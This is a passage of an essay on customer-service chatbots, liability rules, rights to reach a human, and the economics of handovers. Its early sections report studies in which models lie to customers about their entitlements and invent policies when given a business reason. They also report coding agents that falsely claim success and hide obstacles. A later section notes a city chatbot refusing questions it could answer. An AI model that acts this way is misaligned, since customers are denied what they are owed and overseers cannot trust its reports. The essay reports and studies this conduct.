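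A chatbot may also deny that a customer is owed something even when it can state her rights correctly. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in August. Researchers wrote 112 cases about matters such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims, based on real laws and company policies. In 64 of them, the customer was entitled to what she asked for. The model first answered a neutral question about her rights. It then dealt with a simulated customer under private instructions that gave it a business reason to refuse her but did not tell it to lie. The researchers scored it for lying only if it had answered the first question correctly, which rules out simple ignorance of the entitlement.

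Across all the models, about a quarter of the scored conversations contained a lie. The averages conceal enormous differences:

| Model | Lied when it had only a business reason | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The ranges cover customers who began with low, medium or high trust in the chatbot. Each figure comes from at most 64 conversations, so 2% means a single lie. Outside debt collection, between 82% and 96% of the lies included a made-up policy, such as a rule against refunding opened packages. A customer would struggle to tell such a lie from a hallucination like Cursor's.

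The models lied about as often to simulated customers who trusted them as to those who didn't, but the distrustful customers caught more of the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies told without an instruction to lie, while trusting customers caught 32%. Real customers might catch fewer, because they often can't look up the policy and their own case records as the simulated customers could.

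The choice of model and the instructions it is given therefore both matter. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never lied on its own but lied in over a third of conversations when told to. A deployer could not plausibly blame the model's autonomy for lies it was instructed to tell. In further tests on a few downloadable models, training on honest replies reduced lying.

### Claims about things the chatbot has not done

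A chatbot with tools can tell a customer that it has opened a dispute or cancelled a card when it hasn't. This may have happened to one customer who complained to the CFPB.

Most of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that write software. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims in such agents' reports and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. This percentage is a share of the false claims and does not measure how often agents make them. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had sent its work to the wrong place. A refund to a closed account would be a similar mistake in customer service.

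*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which researchers broke an agent's tools or removed files it needed, and agents hid the obstacle and reported success.

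False claims about actions should be easier to catch than other false answers, because the deployer can check its log to see which tools the chatbot used. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) treats a result as made up if the final answer asserts it, only a tool could have supplied it, and no tool returned anything. The rule excludes statements of intent, so it would miss an empty promise such as "a colleague will call you tomorrow." To catch that, the deployer has to check whether anyone booked the call.

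The institution can also prevent many of the chatbot's false claims by having the dispute system itself send the customer a reference number. The chatbot then doesn't need to write that the dispute is open, and a customer who receives no number knows that something is wrong.

### Honest handover

In an **honest handover**, the chatbot tells the customer what it cannot do, does not invent obstacles or actions, and gives her a working way to reach someone who can act. Cursor's chatbot could have given a ticket number and said that it had found no explanation for the logouts and had passed the question to an engineer, but this reply would have been honest only if the ticket existed.

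*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, offers a practical test of whether a chatbot's reply connects the customer with a person. The reply passes if it transfers her, opens a ticket for a human specialist, tells her that a human will contact her or links to an immediate live chat. A telephone number, an email address or a link to the general help page does not count, because the customer has to start again. The test is a little too strict about telephone numbers, since a direct line to a fraud team that answers at once may be the best route. It also accepts callbacks too easily, because it checks only the chatbot's reply and would count a promise that nobody had recorded.

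Some companies already promise access to a person. Thunderbird, which makes email software, says its AI assistants always offer a way to reach human support and will not pretend to be human. It does not say what the support staff are allowed to decide, which matters just as much when a customer wants a refund that the chatbot is not allowed to give.

A handover can be honest without being immediate. The chatbot can promise a callback on Tuesday if the appointment is in an employee's calendar, though a customer whose card has been stolen needs help sooner. Handover also cannot replace accurate answers, because a customer who believes a wrong answer, as Moffatt did, has no reason to ask for an employee.

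## How the rules compare and what they reward

An institution can fail a customer by giving her a false answer or by keeping her from a person who could help. Most rules deal mainly with one of these failures:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What the institution pays | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | A careless false statement that a customer relies on | The customer | Her loss | False answers |
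| German unfair competition law | A statement likely to mislead | Competitors and consumer associations | Costs, then up to €250,000 per repeat | False answers |
| US Regulation E | A report of an unauthorised payment | The customer or a regulator | Her loss, $100 to $1,000 more, and her lawyer's fees | Blocked access, if the chatbot misses the report |
| EU rule on financial services sold online | A request for a person | National authorities | Depends on the country | Mainly blocked access |
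| Spain's Law 10/2025 | A request for a person | Public authorities | Usually €150 to €1 million | Mainly blocked access |
| California's AB 1609 | A request for a person | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation | Blocked access |
| New York City's proposal | An undisclosed chatbot, a loop or repeated wrong answers | The city | Civil penalties | Both |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A serious decision by software alone | The person affected and data protection authorities | Compensation, and fines of up to 4% of turnover or €20 million | Neither, only wrong decisions |

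The table leaves out US public agencies, which usually pay nothing for wrong advice. Only New York City's proposal clearly covers both failures, and the city has not adopted it.

### Shavell's model of care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the standard theory of how liability affects care. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, lets *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost:

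*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under strict liability, the company pays *h* after every accident, so it faces the same total and chooses the same level of care. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require the best level, the company will choose it, because falling short would cost more.

Both results assume that everyone who is harmed and entitled to damages recovers them. If only a share *q* do, a strictly liable company minimises *x* + *qp*(*x*)*h* and spends too little on care. Shavell's remedy is to multiply damages by 1/*q*, so that the damages paid on successful claims equal the total harm.

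Another weakness of negligence is that a company that has taken the required care has no reason to limit how much of the activity it does, because it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. For a chatbot, the amount of activity is the number of conversations it handles. A bank could test its chatbot as thoroughly as any court would require, move another million conversations from staff to the chatbot, and leave customers to bear the cost of the remaining errors. Mark Walters made this kind of argument when he said OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, and the Georgia judge rejected it.

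### A million conversations

Suppose a company's chatbot handles one million conversations a year and misleads the customer in 1% of them. If these 10,000 customers lose $650 each, roughly what Moffatt won, their losses total $6.5 million. If 2% of them recover their loss, the company pays $130,000. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

The company could have the chatbot hand over to a person the 5% of conversations in which its answer is least certain. At $6 each, that would cost $300,000. If it prevented 60% of the harm, customers would be $3.9 million better off, but the company would save only 2% of that, or $78,000. The company would therefore lose $222,000, even though the benefit to customers would be 13 times the cost of the handovers.

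The result depends on the claim rate, the share of misled customers who recover their loss:

| Claim rate | Company pays without handovers | Handovers save the company | Net effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $32,500 | $19,500 | −$280,500 |
| 2% | $130,000 | $78,000 | −$222,000 |
| 7.7% | $500,000 | $300,000 | 0 |
| 20% | $1,300,000 | $780,000 | +$480,000 |
| 100% | $6,500,000 | $3,900,000 | +$3,600,000 |

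There seem to be no published claim rates for chatbot errors. The nearest evidence is a 2019 US Federal Trade Commission study of class action settlements in which people had to submit a claim. The median claim rate was 9%, but only 4% when larger settlements counted for more. Those people had been notified that they could get money. A customer misled by a chatbot gets no such notice and would usually have to start the claim herself, so even 2% may be too high.

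Customers gain more than the handovers cost if the average loss is above $50, but at a 2% claim rate, the company gains only if it is above $2,500. Many of the errors a shop's or bank's chatbot might make, such as misstating a fee or refund rule, probably cause losses between those figures.

Shavell's multiplier would be 50 here, so each successful claimant would receive $32,500 for a loss of $650. Few courts would award that. Even triple damages, which US law allows in some cases of bank error, would raise the company's saving only to $234,000. Legal costs also increase the saving. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. If the company bore an extra dollar of costs for each dollar of ordinary damages, handovers would save it $156,000, still about half of what they cost.

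In the table, the company is liable however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a court might accept the handovers as reasonable care. The company would then save the full $130,000 and break even at a claim rate of 4.6%, because the customers it still misled could no longer prove carelessness. This is a reason to tell companies clearly what reasonable care involves, as the British CMA's guidance begins to do.

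Weak liability still rewards cheap precautions. If checking the policy pages costs $20,000 and prevents a fifth of the harm, the company saves $26,000 at a 2% claim rate. It would therefore correct an outdated page but not pay staff to take 50,000 more conversations.

### Penalties and group actions

Avoiding a fine could make up the $222,000 shortfall. If the company faced a 5% chance each year of a $5 million fine for misleading customers, removing that risk through handovers would save it another $250,000 a year on average. If the maximum fine were $1 million, the chance would have to be about 22% to cover the shortfall.

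The penalty would have to be for false answers, but the main penalties in Spain and California are for failing to provide a person on request.

Group actions, in which one case covers many people, could also change the company's decision. If it had a 10% chance each year of having to compensate all 10,000 customers, it would pay an average of $650,000 a year. Handovers would save 60% of that, or $390,000, which is more than they cost.

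Group actions suit some chatbot errors much better than others. If a scripted chatbot gave everyone the same false refund rule, a court could consider the statement once. A language model may have given 10,000 people slightly different answers, and each person might have to show what they read and that they relied on it. US courts often refuse to allow class actions for misrepresentation for this reason. Arbitration clauses are another obstacle to group actions.

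EU countries must let approved consumer associations seek compensation for groups of consumers, but some require each person to opt in, and few may bother. When the British association Which? sued JJB Sports in 2007 over price-fixed football shirts, only about 130 buyers joined the claim. If as few people joined a claim over what a chatbot said, it would hardly affect the company's calculation.

### Customers who ask for a person and customers who don't

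A right to human contact helps people who know they need a person. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes Amy Pollick, who asked PayPal for help after hackers emptied her account. The chatbot said it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer. A working right to contact would have given her the human help she knew she needed.

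Moffatt, by contrast, had no reason to question the chatbot's answer, and neither did the car salesman who relied on the US tax agency's assistant. Liability can help people like Moffatt because they can claim after they discover the error.

Still, some misled customers question what a chatbot tells them. Liang doubted the chatbot's account of a college campus and checked it, and Cursor's customers compared notes on Reddit. An employee could have corrected the answer for people like them. A customer who reaches an employee can also help others if the employee reports the error and someone fixes it.

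Even so, the effect is probably small. In the example above, the 60% reduction in harm depended on the chatbot choosing which conversations to hand over. If it handed over only when customers asked, and 5% of the misled customers were suspicious enough to ask, staff would prevent only $325,000 of the $6.5 million in harm, even if they corrected every error in those conversations.

Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation makes the current division between private lawsuits and public enforcement look odd. He argues that liability has an advantage when victims can easily see how they were harmed, and that regulation has one when the state must investigate to find out. A customer stuck in a chatbot loop knows it at once, but only public prosecutors can enforce California's AB 1609. A customer given a false answer may never find out, but her main way to recover her money is to sue. An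 authority that could inspect transcripts would find many more of these errors.

The present arrangement has a practical reason. Someone who has lost 40 minutes to a chatbot has too little at stake to hire a lawyer. A fixed sum for each violation, like the $100 to $1,000 under US banking law, would partly solve this but could turn a trivial delay into an expensive lawsuit. In its April 2026 letter, CalChamber welcomed AB 1609's lack of a private right of action.

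### Warnings and vague answers

Liability could also lead companies to add disclaimers or make their chatbots less useful. A disclaimer under the chat window costs almost nothing. If it defeated half the claims in the example, the company would save $65,000, nearly as much as it would save with $300,000 worth of handovers, but customers would lose as much as before. A chatbot that answers every difficult question with a link to the terms and conditions would also reduce claims cheaply.

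The cases only partly support this worry. Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, but the Hangzhou court also required work on accuracy, and the court in Hamm refused to assume that customers distrust a company's chatbot. Given these rulings, a company would be unwise to rely on a general warning.

Vague answers are a more realistic concern. Aesthetify had its chatbot answer questions about specialists neutrally, when a plain "no" would have been more useful to patients. New York City faced little risk of liability, but its MyCity chatbot still began refusing questions it could answer, apparently because of bad publicity.

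A right to reach a person makes vague answers more expensive for the company, because a customer who gets a useless answer is likely to ask for a person, and the company then pays the $6. A company that is liable for false answers and also has to staff its queue will often find it cheapest to make the chatbot accurate. Each rule therefore makes up for some of the other's weakness, provided the company expects to pay under both.

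### No measurements of liability's effect on chatbots

No study appears to have measured how liability changes chatbot design. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) compares Air Canada's chatbot with the Chevrolet dealer's and predicts a patchwork of rulings, but does not examine what companies did afterwards. In February 2024, Ars Technica reported that Air Canada's chatbot seemed to have disappeared from its website. The airline might have removed it because of the ruling, or because it planned to replace an old system.

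Medicine offers better evidence that liability affects behaviour, and that more liability is not always better. The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that limits on malpractice liability in US states reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, without substantially increasing deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering some care to protect themselves from lawsuits. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a needless warning or referral. But doctors face much larger claims than most chatbot deployers, so the size of the effect may be different for chatbots.

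California's act will give researchers a chance to measure the effect of a right to reach a person. They could ask to speak to a person at companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold, before and after 1 January 2027, and compare the waits. The effect of liability for false answers would be harder to measure, because that liability already applies to companies of every size.

### Sales and disclosure

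Companies also worry about losing customers. In the example, suppose that a fifth of misled customers leave and that each would have brought in $200 of future profit. Handovers would then save the company another $240,000, enough to make them worthwhile even at a 2% claim rate. This pressure depends on customers discovering the error and being able to switch.

Companies have a reason to offer a helpful chatbot before a sale, because it can increase sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a large online retail platform in autumn 2023. Among about 44,600 customers who asked a question before buying, the platform randomly gave some a language model chatbot and sent the rest an automatic message that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by up to 16.3%.

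Fang and colleagues found no worsening in returns or ratings across the AI applications they could examine in detail, which suggests that the extra sales did not come mainly from false promises. But the platform did not share the transcripts, so nobody could check the answers. Businesses also gain the most from honesty before a sale, since afterwards an accurate answer may mean paying a refund.

An older experiment seemed to show that telling customers they were talking to a chatbot would greatly reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times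 as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%, and customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of an automated call. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections to the chatbot's speech made them more likely to respond, even when it had identified itself. A company can obey a disclosure rule and still make its chatbot sound human.

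In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The AI moved opinions by about the same amount without a label (12.6 points on a 100-point scale) as with a prominent AI label (13.1 points). At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. When the researchers also told participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and showed them its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

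These experiments measured different outcomes (purchases, responses to calls and political opinions), so they don't prove that disclosure does less harm to companies now than it used to. The 2019 customers were on the telephone, and many probably had little experience of AI. Luo, Tong and colleagues found that customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly. A company with a typed chat in 2026 probably loses little by labelling it.

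The AI label probably protects customers very little. Almost 98% of people who saw it remembered it, yet the chatbot persuaded them just as much. This also counts against general warnings that answers may be wrong. Such a warning differs from a label, but a court should want evidence that it makes readers more careful before treating their trust as unreasonable.

In a field experiment reported in *More Than a Bot* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2024), customers who knew that humans were involved behind a chatbot wrote as they would to a person. The chatbot could handle fewer of their requests automatically, and employees had more work. Deployers therefore have a financial reason not to tell customers that they could reach a person, which is a good argument for requiring a notice of the right to reach one.

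### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Doctorow (2026) argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that we can generally assume a company that replaces a person with AI doesn't care whether the job is done well. People sometimes cite two companies that brought people back as evidence that the market corrects this by itself.

Klarna's return to human staff was smaller than the headlines suggested. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new scheme had two agents when Siemiatkowski announced it in May 2025. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first" and was not replacing most employees who left. According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, Klarna had expected its chatbot to improve profit by $40 million in 2024, so it had little reason to abandon the chatbot.

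By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting enthusiastic customers to answer questions part-time. In *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026), Siemiatkowski says that everyone who wants a human should get one, which he calls "VIP service". He also says that satisfaction scores are "through the roof", but gives no figures. He expects Klarna's workforce to fall from more than 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030. Customers might reasonably wonder whether access to a person will remain free.

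Klarna's chatbot may not have been the problem. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and called it "underwhelming" because it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to staff, but he praised it for not hallucinating. For customers with unusual problems, an unimpressive chatbot that quickly passes them to staff is much better than one that makes up answers.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia came under pressure from employees after it introduced a voice bot and announced 45 job cuts. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank refused to disclose its call volumes, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then reversed the cuts, apologised to the employees and told Information Age that it "should have been more thorough".

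The bank kept using AI after the reversal. Its retail business had an AI agent that directs customers to support, and in July 2026 the bank was extending it to other parts of the business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. In November the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced parliamentary questions about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

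Doctorow's claim is too sweeping, since Klarna did respond when quality suffered. But both companies reacted to problems they could see, such as dissatisfied customers and long queues. Neither example shows that a company will look for false answers that nobody has complained about.

### Suppliers' prices and contracts

A deployer's contract with its supplier can encourage or discourage handovers. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If the price were $1.50 per conversation, the company in the example would save $75,000 on its 50,000 handovers, and its break-even claim rate would fall from 7.7% to 5.8%.

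The same price gives the supplier the opposite incentive, because it earns nothing when its chatbot hands a customer over to a person. The effect depends heavily on which conversations count as successes. Intercom, a competitor, has charged 99 cents for each "resolution" and included customers who left without asking for more help. Such a contract pays the supplier for some customers who gave up. A deployer could instead agree to pay only if the customer does not return within a week, or if an audit of transcripts confirms that the answer was right.

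Contracts also determine who ultimately pays for a false answer. The large model developers generally promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output, but not against claims that an answer was wrong. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. At $1 per conversation, the cap in the example would be $1 million. That would cover the $130,000 in ordinary claims, if the supplier had agreed to pay them, but not a $6.5 million group action.

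Fullpath, which supplied the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, accepted responsibility for the flaw that the prankster exploited. This cost Fullpath little because nobody bought a car for a dollar. A supplier would probably be less willing to accept responsibility for a real loss, especially if the loss came from an outdated policy page that the deployer had supplied.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

Some insurers have become reluctant to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

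The Verisk exclusions would rarely affect a claim like Moffatt's, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury, damaged property and certain other wrongs such as defamation, and would not normally pay for a misquoted fare. They would matter more to a company facing a defamation claim like Walters's. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion extended to professional liability insurance, which is the usual cover for purely financial loss.

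Excluding chatbot mistakes from a company's insurance may make the company more careful, because it has to pay for them itself. In Shavell's model, full insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is. But a small company without insurance may be unable to pay for a large loss. The exclusion makes little difference for claims of a few hundred dollars, which usually fall below the deductible.

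An insurer that can measure how careful companies are can charge the careful ones less. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI. Armilla tests the system first and pays if its performance later drops, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. This rewards a deployer for keeping its chatbot as accurate as it was when tested. But a chatbot whose error rate stayed at 5% would not trigger a payment, and its customers would still need to prove their claims against the deployer.

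### Whether human reviewers catch errors

All these rules assume that a person will do better than the chatbot. A person who knows the policy and can look up the case often will. But research gives less reason for confidence when the person's job is to check a machine's output.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who did a simulated flying task with an automated aid missed problems the aid failed to report far more often than people who watched the instruments without one. An employee who approves a chatbot's replies to customers works in similar conditions. If the employee approves 400 replies a day and 1% are wrong, only four errors will appear among 396 good answers, and they will read just as smoothly.

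*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because officials can point to the human in charge. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

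Green's argument concerns people who supervise decisions, so it applies more directly to a right to human review than to a right to human contact. A customer who reaches an employee can explain what the chatbot misunderstood, so the employee does not have to spot the error alone. This does not help if the employee just asks the same AI and reads out its answer.

Human reviewers may also take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she discusses the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators blamed operators who were working with misleading instruments.

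Customer service staff face less legal risk, because customers normally sue the company, which is responsible for both its employees and its chatbot. Staff are more likely to be blamed within the company. A manager may discipline the employee who approved a false reply but leave the target of 400 replies a day unchanged.

It is fairer to hold reviewers responsible for AI output when they have the time and training to check it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that lawyers must answer for invented material in documents they sign, since AI fabrication is a foreseeable risk. A lawyer can look up every case before signing, but a call-centre employee with less than a minute for each reply can't check it as thoroughly.

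Some laws now specify what a reviewer must be able to do. Elliott reports that Colorado's rewritten law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a trained reviewer who can overturn the result. The law covers consequential decisions, such as those on credit, housing and insurance, so it would not have helped Pollick recover her $125. California's new privacy rules let a business avoid offering an opt-out from automated decisions if it provides a human appeal. This gives businesses a reason to provide an appeal but does not ensure that the reviewer has enough time.

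Making employees identifiable may help too. Jung's *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* found that staff who knew customers could see their identities responded to complaints faster and more effectively. But customers also favoured staff from the ethnic majority, so an employee number would be safer than a name and photograph. Spain's law requires the person who takes over from a chatbot to identify themselves, and an employee number would meet that requirement only if the authorities accept it as identification.
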